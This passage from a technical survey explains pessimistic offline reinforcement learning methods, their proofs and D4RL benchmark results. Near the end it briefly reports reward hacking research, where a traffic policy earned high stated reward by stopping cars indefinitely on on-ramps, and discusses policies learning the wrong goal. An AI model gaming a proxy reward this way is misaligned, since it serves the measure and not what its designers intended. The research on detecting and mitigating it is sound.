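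Evidence on whether support matching works better than probability matching is mixed. Kumar and colleagues replaced MMD with KL in BEAR and found that KL did worse on data from a half-trained policy, even after careful tuning. Wu and colleagues found no distance measure that was consistently better, and two measures designed to match only the support brought no clear benefit. They report that they had at first wrongly concluded that KL was worse than MMD, because they had not tuned the learning rate and penalty strength separately for each variant. They attribute the lack of benefit from support matching to the simulated robot tasks, where noise in the recorded behavior produces many different states but few different actions in any one state. A policy then has little room to match the support without also roughly matching the probabilities. They expect the distinction to matter more in tasks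 with few states, like the example with ten equally common actions.

Wu and colleagues also found that the value penalty did slightly better than policy regularization in most cases, although it was a little more sensitive to its settings. *BRAC+* (2021), a later refinement, proves that under mild assumptions the learned Q-values can still diverge when only the policy is regularized, and adds a penalty on the Q-function's gradient to prevent this.

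### A single added term

The simplest behavior constraint is TD3+BC, which Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, built from a standard actor-critic algorithm called TD3. The policy π(s) outputs one action instead of a distribution, and its objective gains a term for imitation:

maximize over π: E_data[λ · Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²]

The first term rewards actions with high Q-values, and the second penalizes the squared distance from the recorded action a. Fujimoto and Gu's only other change to TD3 was to rescale the state features. The method needs no generative model and no estimate of the behavior policy.

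In the drug example, suppose the recorded doses in similar patients average 2 units, and the Q-network extends the trend in the data so that each extra unit adds 1 to the value. Setting the derivative to zero gives a dose of 2 + λ/2. The policy therefore gives 2 units with λ = 0, which is pure behavior cloning, 2.5 units with λ = 1, and 10 units with λ = 16.

The squared-distance imitation term pulls the policy towards the average of the recorded actions, which may lie outside the support of the data. If some physicians gave 1 unit and an equal number gave 3, the squared distance is smallest at 2 units, a dose that nobody recorded. BCQ's generative model can in principle reproduce both groups of doses, and MMD can distinguish the two groups from their midpoint.

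The critic in TD3+BC has no penalty. *SelfBC* (2024) gives the critic's target, which is the same as in TD3: the reward plus the discounted value of the policy's own action in the next state, with a little noise added to the action and the value taken from the lower of two Q-networks. An unrecorded action can therefore still enter the backup if the policy proposes it, though the imitation term makes this less likely. TD3+BC also normalizes the Q term so that one value of λ can work for datasets with different reward scales, whereas in CQL and BRAC the right α depends on the scale of the labels. Normalization does not help if the labels favor the wrong action, because rescaling all the values leaves their order unchanged.

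### Using only recorded actions in the backup

BCQ, BEAR, BRAC and TD3+BC all evaluate the Q-function on actions that a network proposes, which may not be in the dataset. Implicit Q-learning (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021, *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*) avoids this during value learning. It still has to estimate the value of the best recorded action, because averaging over recorded actions would give only the value of the behavior policy.

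The solution is a second network, V(s), that estimates an *expectile* of the recorded Q-values in a state. An ordinary average is the number that minimizes the squared differences from the data. An expectile minimizes the same squares with unequal weights, τ for values above it and 1 − τ for values below it. The loss for V is

E_data[w · (Q(s, a) − V(s))²], where w = τ if Q(s, a) ≥ V(s), and w = 1 − τ otherwise

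With τ = 0.5 the weights are equal and V is the average. With τ = 0.9, a value above V counts nine times as much as one equally far below, so V moves up towards the highest recorded values.

Suppose that 90% of the recorded actions in a state have a Q-value of 0 and 10% have a Q-value of 1. At the minimum, the upward and downward pulls balance:

0.1 · τ · (1 − V) = 0.9 · (1 − τ) · V

so V = 0.1τ / (0.1τ + 0.9(1 − τ)). The second row of the table repeats the calculation with the good action in only 1% of the records.

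| Share of records with value 1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.7 | τ = 0.9 | τ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.50 |

As τ approaches 1, V approaches 1, the value of the best recorded action, without exceeding it. Kostrikov and colleagues prove this in general for exact values. They used τ = 0.7 for simulated walking and running robots and τ = 0.9 for mazes. Setting τ very close to 1 makes training harder, because V then depends on a few extreme records.

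The Q-function learns from an ordinary squared error, with V in place of the maximum:

E_data[(r + γ · V(s′) − Q(s, a))²]

At the junction, if A and B appear equally often and τ is 0.9, V is 0.9 × 1.1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 1.07. The step before the junction then gets a target of 0.96. Its true value is 0.90, and ordinary Q-learning would give it a target of 1.80.

Using two networks also keeps IQL from overvaluing actions that occasionally get lucky. Suppose the values 0 and 1 came from a single action, which leads to a good state 10% of the time. Its true value is 0.1, but an expectile taken directly over the outcomes would give 0.5 at τ = 0.9, as if the program could choose the outcome. IQL avoids this because the Q-function averages over the outcomes of each action before V takes an expectile over the actions. The averaging works only if the data contain enough records of the action.

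The backups never use a policy, so IQL has to extract one from the learned values. It imitates the recorded actions but gives more weight to the better ones:

maximize over π: E_data[exp(η · (Q(s, a) − V(s))) · log π(a|s)]

The setting η controls how strongly the values affect the policy. With η = 0 every record has the same weight, and the result is behavior cloning. In the example with τ = 0.9 and V = 0.5, η = 3 gives a record of the good action a weight of about 4.5 and a record of a poor one about 0.22. The resulting policy takes the good action 69% of the time, compared with 10% in the data. In the tabular case, the KL penalty in BRAC produces the same policy with α = 1/η. IQL therefore constrains action probabilities when it extracts the policy, even though its value learning constrains only the support.

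Repeated backups matter when good behavior is scattered across the data. Kostrikov and colleagues built a small U-shaped maze with a single reward at the goal, and recorded one optimal trajectory and 99 random ones. Learning the value of the recorded behavior and then improving on it once gave values that faded too quickly with distance from the goal and produced a poor policy. IQL with τ = 0.95 came close to the optimal values.

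### Why implicit Q-learning is pessimistic without a penalty

IQL is pessimistic because it computes the expectile only over recorded actions. An unrecorded action cannot raise V, whatever the Q-network's estimate for it, so the effect on the backup is the same as if every unrecorded action had a value below all the recorded ones. IQL's losses do not subtract a penalty from any value, and the expectile even leans towards the higher recorded values.

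Actions with few records are at a disadvantage too. In the table, cutting the good action's share of the records from 10% to 1% lowers V from 0.50 to 0.08 at τ = 0.9, although the action is just as good. As in CQL, only an action's share of the records matters, not their number. IQL also uses the lower of two Q-networks' estimates when it trains V and the policy, which adds a little explicit pessimism.

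IQL does not guarantee a lower bound. At the junction, V is 1.07 although every action is worth 1, because the expectile gives more weight to the recorded action whose estimate is too high from sampling noise. The extracted policy can also take unrecorded actions when it runs. Kostrikov and colleagues represent it as a bell curve over actions, and fitting one bell curve to two separate groups of good actions puts probability on the gap between them.

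IQL has proved sensitive to details that are unimportant in theory. In *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Kang, Ma and colleagues (2023) changed one implementation choice at a time on the robot tasks. Training the policy after the value networks instead of alongside them cut the total score by 16%, although the policy does not affect the values. Setting the expectile too high lowered the score by about as much.

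### Current use and comparison

TD3+BC is a standard baseline in recent research. The 2026 textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* teaches it as one, and *Expert or not?* (2025), on assessing the quality of offline datasets, credits it with good results on a variety of tasks. Kang and colleagues benchmarked eight popular algorithms in 2023, including CQL, IQL and TD3+BC but not BCQ, BEAR or BRAC, whose ideas are now found mainly in their successors. Recent sources give less evidence of practical use. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) concludes that the successes of reinforcement learning as a whole still depend on accurate simulators, which offline methods are meant to do without.

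The methods differ in how strictly they hold the policy to the data, but none of them checks whether a recorded reward is right. Suppose that in some state of the soccer records, players tapped the ball on the spot 10% of the time and passed 90% of the time, and that false labels give tapping a value of 1 and passing a value of 0. Discrete BCQ with t = 0.3 excludes tapping, because tapping is only 0.1/0.9 = 0.11 times as frequent as passing. IQL with η = 3 taps 69% of the time. If players had tapped 30% of the time, the ratio would be 0.43, and BCQ would permit tapping and always choose it because of the false labels.

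The table compares these methods with CQL. "Ordinary" means Q-learning or its actor-critic equivalent, with no pessimism except, in some cases, using the lower of two Q-networks' estimates.

| Method | Where pessimism enters | Setting that controls it | Imitation extreme | Opposite extreme | Do reward labels affect the pessimistic part? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCQ, continuous actions | Candidate actions, in the policy and the backup | Number of candidates n, shift limit Φ | n = 1, Φ = 0 | Ordinary, with n very large and Φ the full range | No, the generative model learns from actions only |
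| BCQ, discrete actions | Exclusion of rare actions, in the policy and the backup | Threshold t | t near 1 (most common action only) | Ordinary, at t = 0 | No |
| BEAR | Constraint on the actor | MMD limit ε | ε near 0 | Ordinary, with ε very large | Not the MMD or its limit, but the weight adapts to a policy that the labels influence |
| BRAC | Penalty on the actor, and optionally on the target | Penalty strength α | α very large | Ordinary, at α = 0 | Not the distance measure, but large rewards can outweigh it |
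| TD3+BC | Imitation term for the actor | Weight λ on the Q-value | λ = 0 | Ordinary, with λ very large | Not the imitation term, and normalization reduces the effect of reward scale |
| IQL | Backup over recorded actions, then weighted imitation | Expectile τ, weighting η | η = 0 | Q-learning over recorded actions only, with τ near 1 and η very large | Not the exclusion of unrecorded actions, but the labels determine the weights on recorded ones |
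| CQL | Penalty in the loss for the Q-function | Penalty strength α | α very large | Ordinary, at α = 0 | Only through the learned values, which determine the actions it pushes down |

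## Proofs: what the guarantees assume about the reward

The theorems about conservative Q-learning compare a learned value with a "true" value, defined as the return under the same reward function that produced the labels. Later proofs make weaker assumptions about the data. For example, they don't require every action to have some probability of appearing in it, so they show more clearly what pessimism achieves. They still assume that the reward function behind the labels is the true one.

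### How a lucky record misleads a learner

Pessimism is easiest to analyze in a *multi-armed bandit*, a problem with one state and one decision, in which each action gives a noisy reward. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) uses a bandit to show how a fixed dataset can mislead a learner that averages the recorded rewards of each action and takes the action with the highest average. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the average of N records has a standard error of 1/√N, so the average for a rarely recorded action can be far from its true mean reward.

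Suppose that action A has a true mean reward of 0.5 and 100 records, while ten other actions each have a true mean reward of 0 and one record. A's average will be close to 0.5, with a standard error of 0.1. The highest of the ten single records will be about 1.54 on average, and at least one of them will exceed A's average about 97% of the time. The learner then takes an action with a true mean of 0 because its only record happened to be high.

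Subtracting a penalty of 3/√N from each average lowers A's by 0.3 and each of the others' by 3. A's score is then about 0.2, so one of the others beats it only if its single record exceeds about 3.2, which happens in fewer than 1% of datasets.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025), a survey of the theory, gives the general argument. If the penalty is large enough for every score to be a lower bound on the action's true mean, then the chosen action, which has the highest score, has a true mean at least as high as the best action's score. The loss is therefore at most the difference between the best action's true mean and its score, which is at most twice its penalty. Here the bound is 0.6, which is too loose to be useful, but with 10,000 records of A it would be 0.06. The bound does not depend on the number of records of the ten bad actions.

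### Three parts of a policy's loss

Jin and colleagues extend this to tasks with H steps. Let Q̂ be the learned Q-function, and let ι(s, a) be the exact backup of the learned values minus Q̂(s, a). The exact backup uses the real probabilities of rewards and next states, so ι is negative where the learner overrates an action. If π* is the optimal policy and π̂ the learned one, the loss of π̂ from a given start state is

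V(π*) − V(π̂) = −Σ E_π̂[ι] + Σ E_π*[ι] + Σ E_π*[Σₐ (π*(a|s) − π̂(a|s)) · Q̂(s, a)]

The outer sums run over the H steps, and each E is an average over the states (and, for ι, the actions) that the policy in the subscript visits. The term with E_π̂[ι] is the *spurious correlation*. The learned policy and the errors come from the same dataset, so the policy tends to choose actions that the errors make look better than they are. The term with E_π*[ι] is the *intrinsic uncertainty*, the error along the path of the optimal policy, and that policy does not depend on the dataset. The last term, the *optimization error*, is never positive if the learned policy always takes the action with the highest learned value.

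The table shows the result of applying the formula to the bandit, for a dataset in which A's average is exactly 0.5 and the best single record is 1.54.

| Rule for choosing | Spurious correlation | Intrinsic uncertainty | Optimization error | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average | 1.54 | 0 | −1.04 | 0.50 |
| Highest average minus penalty | −0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |

The penalty makes the spurious correlation negative, at the price of some intrinsic uncertainty.

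*Pessimistic value iteration*, the algorithm that Jin and colleagues propose, does the same in tasks with many steps. It works backward from the last step. At each step, it estimates the backup from the data, subtracts a penalty Γ(s, a), and clips the result between 0 and the largest total reward still available. It then takes the best action and uses that action's value in the backup for the step before. Γ must, with high probability, be at least as large as the error of the estimated backup for every state and action. Algorithms for online learning often *add* such a term instead, to encourage exploration of unfamiliar actions.

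If Γ meets this condition, ι lies between 0 and 2Γ everywhere. The spurious correlation is then never positive, and the loss satisfies

V(π*) − V(π̂) ≤ 2 · Σ E_π*[Γ(s, a)]

The average covers only the states and actions that the optimal policy visits. As long as the data cover that policy's path, poor records of bad actions do no harm, and the optimal policy need not resemble the behavior policy. For tasks in which rewards and transitions are linear in known features, Jin and colleagues give an explicit Γ. They prove that no algorithm can improve on the result except by factors that depend on the number of features and steps. When every state and action has its own table entry, their Γ is a constant divided by √(N + 1), where N is the number of records for that entry. This Γ shrinks as records accumulate, whereas the standard penalty in conservative Q-learning depends on an action's share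 of the records.

Lucky outcomes in the data can also make a policy look as if it has a bad goal. *Spurious Correlation Reduction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Fu and colleagues, 2021) describes a society in which good deeds make a good final state more likely but don't guarantee it, and only the final state brings a reward. In a small sample, some people behave badly and end up well, so a robot that maximizes the recorded return may learn to behave badly. The rewards are correct but the sample is misleading, so a penalty for uncertainty helps, as would more data.

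### The compliance assumption

Pessimistic value iteration needs one assumption about the data, which Jin and colleagues call *compliance*. Given the recorded state and action, the recorded reward and next state must have the same probabilities as in the task on which the policy will be judged. The recorded actions can come from any source, even an adversary, and need not explore the task well.

The reward function therefore both generates the labels and defines the loss that the theorem bounds. In the soccer example, suppose the dataset has 10,000 records of a player tapping the ball on the spot, each with a reward. The dataset is compliant with the task "touch the ball as often as possible", so the theorem applies. Γ is small for tapping because there are so many records of it, so the theorem guarantees a policy that is nearly the best possible at touching the ball, and more data would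 strengthen the guarantee. The dataset is not compliant with the task "win the match", so the theorem does not apply to that task. Some datasets lead to good behavior despite wrong labels, but the separate theorem about them relies on how the data were collected.

For the mouse whose cheese has moved, the reward labels are correct, and whether the theorem applies depends on what the state includes. If the state is only the mouse's position, moving the cheese changes the reward function, and the old records no longer comply. If the state also includes the cheese's position, a single task covers every maze, and the old records comply with it. The theorem then holds for the new maze too, but its bound is useless there because the records contain no data from those states. Γ must therefore be as large as the largest possible error, and the bound exceeds the largest possible loss. In the tabular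 case, clipping sets every learned value in the new maze to 0, so the algorithm picks an action arbitrarily.

Other proofs share this premise. In Jiang and Xie's survey, every recorded reward equals the task's reward function at the recorded state and action. *OPRIDE* (2026), on learning from preferences instead of reward labels, builds on a pessimistic algorithm, described next, that takes the reward function as an input.

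### The worst case over value functions that fit the data

Pessimistic value iteration needs a valid Γ for every state and action, which is hard to obtain for a neural network. It can also be too cautious, because it subtracts a penalty at every step. *Bellman-consistent pessimism*, which Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021) proposed in a paper of the same name, applies pessimism only once, at the start of the task. For each candidate policy π, it collects all the Q-functions in some class that fit the recorded transitions, meaning that their Bellman error for π is at most a small threshold ε. It then chooses the policy that solves

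maximize over π: min over f in F(π) of f(s₀, π)

Here F(π) is the set of functions that fit, and f(s₀, π) is the value f assigns to following π from the start state s₀.

At the junction from the first section, the data never contain action C, so a Q-function can give C any value and still fit the data. The lowest value in F(π) for a policy that takes C could then be 0. For a policy that takes A, the data keep the value close to 1 at the junction and close to 0.73 three steps earlier. The method therefore ranks the policy that takes A higher, without subtracting anything from A's value.

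Xie and colleagues compare the resulting policy π̂ with any other policy π. In the simplified form that Jiang and Xie give, the loss is, up to a constant factor, at most

(V_max/(1 − γ)) · √(C · log(|F| · |Π|/δ)/n)

V_max is the largest possible return, n is the number of records, |F| and |Π| are the numbers of candidate Q-functions and policies, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. C measures how poorly the data cover π. Without pessimism, C has to be the value for the worst-covered candidate policy, which can be too large for the bound to be useful. Jiang and Xie give the example of a task shaped like a branching tree, in which every path is a separate policy. With two actions and 20 steps, there are more than a million paths, and C is at least that large. With pessimism, the data need to cover only the policy we want to match.

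The guarantee still requires that applying the Bellman backup to a function in the class gives another function in the class. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* shows that efficient learning is not always possible even when this condition holds, the class contains the optimal Q-function, and the data cover a good policy.

Practical algorithms lose part of the guarantee. Jiang and Xie explain that the minimization over F(π) is hard to carry out with deep networks, and implementations replace it with ordinary repeated backups, to which the proof does not apply. They also criticize the common penalty on log(π(a|s)/β(a|s)) as a very weak constraint, because the logarithm grows slowly. If a policy always takes an action that has a one-in-a-million probability under β, the penalty is only 13.8 times α.

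But even a perfect implementation would consider only value functions that fit the recorded rewards and compare them only at the recorded start state. An example with two possible goals shows why both restrictions matter.

### A corridor with two goals

A hypothetical corridor has five cells in a row, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. The program starts in cell 3 and can move one cell left or right at each step. In every recorded episode, a coin is in cell 5. The designers want the program to reach the coin, and it receives a reward of 1 when it first enters the coin's cell. The discount factor is 0.9.

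Going right from cell 3 reaches the coin on the second step and is worth 0.9. Going left and then turning back reaches it on the fourth step and is worth 0.9³ = 0.729.

If the goal were "reach the right end of the corridor" instead of "reach the coin", the reward would still be 1 for first entering cell 5, so every recorded transition would be the same. All the methods described so far compute their losses only from the recorded transitions. With the same random seed, the two goals therefore give the same loss at every training step and the same final policy. This holds for any form or strength of pessimism, and for ordinary Q-learning and behavior cloning.

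Conservative Q-learning is an example of what pessimism does instead. Suppose the behavior policy went right 80% of the time in cell 3 and left 20%, the distribution μ is uniform, and α is 0.1. After one update with exact targets, the formula from the conservative Q-learning section, Q = B − α(μ/β − 1), gives the following values.

| | Right | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior policy β | 0.8 | 0.2 |
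| Distribution μ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Target B | 0.900 | 0.729 |
| Correction, −α(μ/β − 1) | +0.0375 | −0.150 |
| Learned value Q | 0.9375 | 0.579 |

The update widens the difference between the two actions from 0.171 to about 0.359. This strengthens the tendency to go right, which serves both goals in the recorded corridor. If the behavior policy had gone left 80% of the time, the same update would have given 0.75 for right and 0.767 for left, so the policy would have gone left, again regardless of the goal.

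Bellman-consistent pessimism cannot separate the goals either, though it comes closer. Suppose the state includes the coin's position. For the policy that always goes right, one Q-function is based on a reward for reaching the coin and another on a reward for reaching the right end. Both fit the data exactly, so both are in F(π). They differ only in states where the coin is not at the right end, but the method evaluates them at the recorded start state, where both give 0.9. A policy that follows the coin also gets 0.9 there, so the two policies tie.

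When the coin moves, a trained network's behavior depends on whether it has learned to respond to the coin or to the position. Episodes with the coin elsewhere would distinguish the two, because entering cell 5 would earn nothing in them. Pessimism does not add such episodes to the dataset, and if the dataset has only a few, a count-based penalty is largest in the states where the coin has moved.

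### When the coin moves

In this example, the coin is in cell 1 and the program again starts in cell 3. Each goal gives a reward of 1 once and does not end the episode, so the program can visit both ends. The table shows four policies' returns under each goal and the lower of the two for each policy.

| Policy | Goal is the coin | Goal is the right end | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go right and stay | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
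| Go left and stay | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Go right, then left | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| Go left, then right | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

The program needs two steps to reach the first end and four more to reach the other, so a reward at the second end is worth 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59. The policy that learned only to go right earns nothing if the goal is the coin. A learner that took the worst case over both goals, starting from this new state, would visit both ends and earn at least 0.59 whichever goal the designers intended. Choosing the order at random would raise the expected return to about 0.75 under either goal.

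This hedge against a wrong goal is pessimism in the ordinary sense of preparing for the worst, but it requires a different worst case from the one in pessimistic value learning. The calculation must start from states that the program will encounter after training and include the rival goals, and the dataset contains neither.

Widening the worst case is difficult because the result depends on which goals are included. The table works because it includes exactly two. A flexible neural network can represent functions that fit the data and give any value in the new state, including 0 for every policy, so Bellman-consistent pessimism run from that state would rank all policies equally. Adding a third candidate goal, under which reaching the right end gives a reward of -1, would also remove the reason to visit both ends, because no policy could then guarantee a return above 0. The designers would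 have to supply a short list of plausible goals, and designers who could write the right list could often add recorded episodes that distinguish the goals instead.

The hedge also depends on the goals being compatible. If the episode stopped as soon as the agent reached either end, no policy could earn both rewards, and choosing a direction at random would give an expected 0.45 under either goal.

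Abdel Sadek and colleagues use a different kind of worst case. They train a policy to minimize its largest expected shortfall from the best possible return across the situations it might face, instead of maximizing its average return. This objective gives weight to rare situations that separate the goals, but the training method must be able to produce those situations, and an offline learner cannot. Proofs about situations missing from the data are recent. *Towards More Efficient, Robust, Instance-adaptive, and Generalizable Sequential Decision making* (2025) presents what it calls the first theoretical study of how offline reinforcement learning generalizes across contexts.

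### Worst cases over rewards

There is one sense in which some pessimistic methods already hedge against wrong rewards. Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, prove that the best policy under a regularized objective is also the best policy against an adversary who changes the reward. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, work out which changes this covers. Their result applies to the KL value penalty in BRAC, with the behavior policy β as the reference. Let Δr(a) be the amount by which the adversary lowers the reward of action a in some state. The policy's return under the changed reward is at least its penalized return under the original one, as long as in every state

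Σₐ β(a|s) · exp(Δr(a)/α) ≤ 1

This guarantee is about rewards, so it is an exception to the rule that pessimism concerns only unrecorded actions. But it covers only a small set of reward changes. Suppose that the behavior policy also goes right 80% of the time in cell 4, one step before the end. The guarantee then covers a drop of at most α · log(1/0.8) in the reward for going right there, which is about 0.022 when α is 0.1. Moving the coin lowers that reward by 1. To cover that change, α would have to be about 4.5, and with that large a penalty the policy would go right in cell 3 about 81% of the time, compared with 80% in the data, which is practically behavior cloning. The guarantee also assumes that the environment still responds to actions as before.

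Work on reward hacking considers a larger set of rewards. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) assumes only that the stated reward is correlated with the true one on the states and actions that some reference policy visits. In a traffic simulation, for example, a policy got a high stated reward by stopping cars indefinitely on on-ramps, which human drivers hardly ever do. The paper proposes penalizing the distance between the states and actions that the new policy visits and those that the reference policy visits.

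Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, take the worst case over every reward function with a given correlation ρ. With both rewards scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy, the improvement in the true reward over that policy is at least

ρ · G − √(1 − ρ²) · √(χ² − G²)

G is the new policy's average stated reward, and χ² is the Pearson divergence between the states and actions the two policies visit. If G is 1 and χ² is 2, a correlation ρ of 0.8 guarantees an improvement of 0.2. If ρ is 0.6, the bound is −0.2, so the new policy may be worse than the reference. This protects against a kind of label error that pessimism over values ignores, but someone has to know or guess ρ.

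The protection does not extend to the corridor. The coin reward and the right-end reward are identical throughout the data, so their correlation is 1 and the subtracted term is zero. The theorem also requires the new policy to visit only states and actions that the reference policy sometimes visits, which excludes the corridor with the coin in cell 1. Liu and colleagues point out that the correlation places no limit on how low the true reward can be in states and actions the reference policy never visits.

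### After training ends

In all these proofs, pessimism governs how the learner chooses a policy. Training usually produces a network that maps states to actions. When the coin is in cell 1, that network produces an action as it would in any other state, without calculating a worst case or lowering any value because the state is unfamiliar.

Batch-constrained Q-learning is a partial exception, because its restriction on actions also applies when the policy runs. But if its model of the recorded actions carries over the split from cell 3, 80% right and 20% left, a threshold of 0.3 rules out going left. The program then walks right, away from the coin, even if its Q-network has learned the intended goal and correctly values going left at 0.9.

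## Benchmark experiments: does pessimism remove extrapolation error?

The guarantees for pessimism hold for tabular problems and idealized function classes, and practical algorithms keep only part of them, so experiments are needed to show whether pessimism also works with deep networks. In the experiments below, researchers train a policy on recorded data from one task and test it on that task with the same reward.

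### Where ordinary learners fail

As described in the first section, DDPG, which has no pessimism, failed on three kinds of recorded data. Fujimoto and colleagues then ran BCQ on the same data and on a harder dataset of 100,000 transitions from an expert that acted at random 30% of the time and added heavy noise to its actions the rest of the time.

BCQ matched or beat the data-collecting policy on all four kinds of dataset using the same settings, and its value estimates stayed stable. It beat every other method except on clean expert data, where behavior cloning did best. On noisy expert data, it clearly outperformed the demonstrator.

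When Fujimoto and colleagues let BCQ shift its candidate actions further from the recorded ones, its scores on expert data fell and its values became less stable. They also recorded 5,000 steps of random behavior in two toy problems, a pendulum and a two-joint arm, and DDPG also learned successfully from this data. Random actions cover such small problems well, so the trouble comes from missing coverage, not from offline training itself.

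The other two tests concern the link between accurate values and good behavior. One policy learned to choose actions on which four or ten Q-networks agreed. This stabilized the values, but the policy still strayed from the expert's actions and did worse than BCQ. With slightly different settings, BCQ's values sometimes became unstable on a simulated running robot after 750,000 training steps, but it still performed well. Fujimoto and colleagues attribute this performance to the part of BCQ that resembles cloning. Imitation alone can produce a good score, so a good score is weak evidence that the values are right.

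### Conservative Q-learning on D4RL

D4RL, a benchmark from 2020, made such comparisons routine. It supplies fixed datasets for simulated robots and scales scores so that a random policy gets about 0 and an expert about 100. Kumar and colleagues used it to compare CQL with cloning, BEAR, BRAC, and the ordinary actor-critic algorithm SAC. The table gives some of their scores. "Medium" data come from a partly trained policy, "random-expert" data combine data from a random policy and an expert, and the AntMaze tasks require a four-legged robot to walk through a maze.

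| Dataset | SAC | Cloning | BEAR | BRAC (value penalty) | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| halfcheetah-random | 30.5 | 2.1 | 25.5 | 28.1 | 35.4 |
| halfcheetah-medium | −4.3 | 36.1 | 38.6 | 45.5 | 44.4 |
| hopper-expert | 0.7 | 109.0 | 110.3 | 3.7 | 109.9 |
| hopper-random-expert | 5.6 | 10.1 | 10.1 | 11.1 | 110.5 |
| walker2d-random-expert | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 91.1 |
| antmaze-medium-play | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 61.2 |
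| antmaze-large-play | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 15.8 |
| pen-cloned (robotic hand) | 23.5 | 56.9 | 26.5 | −2.5 | 39.2 |

SAC fails on most of these datasets, as Fujimoto and colleagues would predict. Its best score in the table is on random data, which contain a wide range of actions.

The expert datasets are a weak test of pessimism. CQL scores 109.9 on hopper-expert, but cloning scores 109.0 without learning any values. The mixed datasets are more informative because a cloned policy imitates the random actions along with the expert ones. On walker2d-random-expert, CQL scores 91.1 and cloning scores 0.7, so CQL must have learned which of the recorded actions were good.

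CQL gains nothing over cloning on several tasks. Cloning scored slightly higher on hopper-medium-expert (111.9 against 111.0) and on halfcheetah-expert (107.0 against 104.8). The advantage over cloning that Kumar and colleagues claim on the robotic-hand tasks depends on the version of CQL. Across all eight hand datasets, the standard version totals 93.6 and cloning 93.9. A variant that builds its penalty from the previous policy totals 116.8, mostly because of one task. Every method scored about 0 on moving a ball with the hand.

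The paper's table probably also contains a copying error. Each of the five rival methods has the same score, to the decimal, on walker2d-medium-expert as on walker2d-mixed, so CQL's large lead on at least one of these may not be reliable.

On Atari games, CQL's advantage was largest when data were scarce. With 1% of the transitions from an online agent's training, CQL scored 14,012 on Q\*bert, while the better of two algorithms without pessimism scored 384. With 10%, the scores were 13,856 and 8,624, and CQL did slightly worse than the better alternative on two of the five games. This is consistent with the theory, in which a learner needs less pessimism as it gets more data.

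### Predicted and actual values

Scores measure extrapolation error only indirectly. Kumar and colleagues also measured it directly on three datasets for Hopper, the one-legged robot. They subtracted each trained policy's actual return from the return its Q-function predicted, so a positive number is an overestimate.

| Dataset | CQL | CQL without the push-up term | Lowest of 2 Q-networks | Lowest of 20 Q-networks | BEAR |
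|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium | −7.5 | −156.7 | 26 trillion | 885,000 | 4.3 |
| hopper-mixed | −10.9 | −22.9 | 15 million | 2,470 | 1,399 |
| hopper-medium-expert | −43.2 | −151.4 | 3.7 million | 24,050 | 65.9 |

A near-expert Hopper policy earns roughly 3 points per step, so its discounted return is about 300 when γ is 0.99. The predictions from the two-network method are therefore meaningless, and even with twenty networks the smallest overestimate is about eight times that return. CQL underestimates on all three datasets, as its main theorem predicts, and the version without the push-up term underestimates more.

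This is good evidence that pessimism replaces runaway overestimation with a much smaller underestimation. However, it covers only one robot, and the size of the error does not predict the score. BEAR overestimated by 1,399 on hopper-mixed and scored 25.3, but on hopper-medium-expert it overestimated by only 65.9 and scored 4.0.

Kumar and colleagues argue that a behavior constraint can leave some extrapolation error. The network uses the same weights to estimate the values of recorded and unrecorded actions, so fitting the recorded ones can raise the others. Kumar and colleagues also report that on some datasets, even with a million samples, the learned values were higher for unrecorded actions than for recorded ones partway through training.

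### Mazes and stronger baselines

Kostrikov and colleagues tested IQL on the same benchmark and included a useful baseline that clones only the best 10% of trajectories. The table shows total scores over each group of datasets. Some entries are missing because the team did not run every method on the last two groups.

| Group | Cloning | Cloning the best 10% | TD3+BC | CQL | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
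| Walking and running (9 datasets) | 466.7 | 666.2 | 677.4 | 698.5 | 692.4 |
| AntMaze (6) | 100.2 | 134.2 | 163.8 | 303.6 | 378.0 |
| Kitchen tasks (3) | 154.5 | – | – | 144.6 | 159.8 |
| Robotic hand (8) | 104.5 | – | – | 93.6 | 118.1 |

On the walking and running tasks, cloning the best trajectories gets 95% of CQL's score. Those datasets contain many good trajectories, so a learner can do well by finding and copying them, without comparing individual actions. That strategy fails in the larger mazes, where hardly any recorded trajectory goes efficiently from start to goal. There the learner has to join pieces of different trajectories, which researchers call *stitching*, and this requires spreading values backward through many backups. IQL scored 39.6 and 47.5 on the two large-maze datasets, against 15.8 and 14.9 for CQL, and 0.0 and 6.0 for cloning the best trajectories. IQL needed a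 high expectile to reach these scores. These results are the best evidence on D4RL that pessimistic value learning does more than imitate.

The margins depend heavily on the baselines. CQL beats Kumar and colleagues' cloning baseline, which totals 115.1 across the three kitchen datasets, but not Kostrikov and colleagues' baseline, which totals 154.5. On walker2d-medium, cloning scored 6.6 in Kumar and colleagues' paper and 75.3 in Kostrikov and colleagues' paper, which used a newer version of the dataset, while CQL's score fell from 79.2 to 72.5. Kostrikov and colleagues point out that some papers had compared their own results on the newer datasets with CQL's results on the older ones, where scores are generally lower.

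CQL's maze results also proved hard to reproduce. The 303.6 in the table comes from Kumar and colleagues' own paper. When Kostrikov and colleagues trained CQL on the same six datasets, it reached a total of only about 150 before they continued with online training.

### Where these methods stand in 2026

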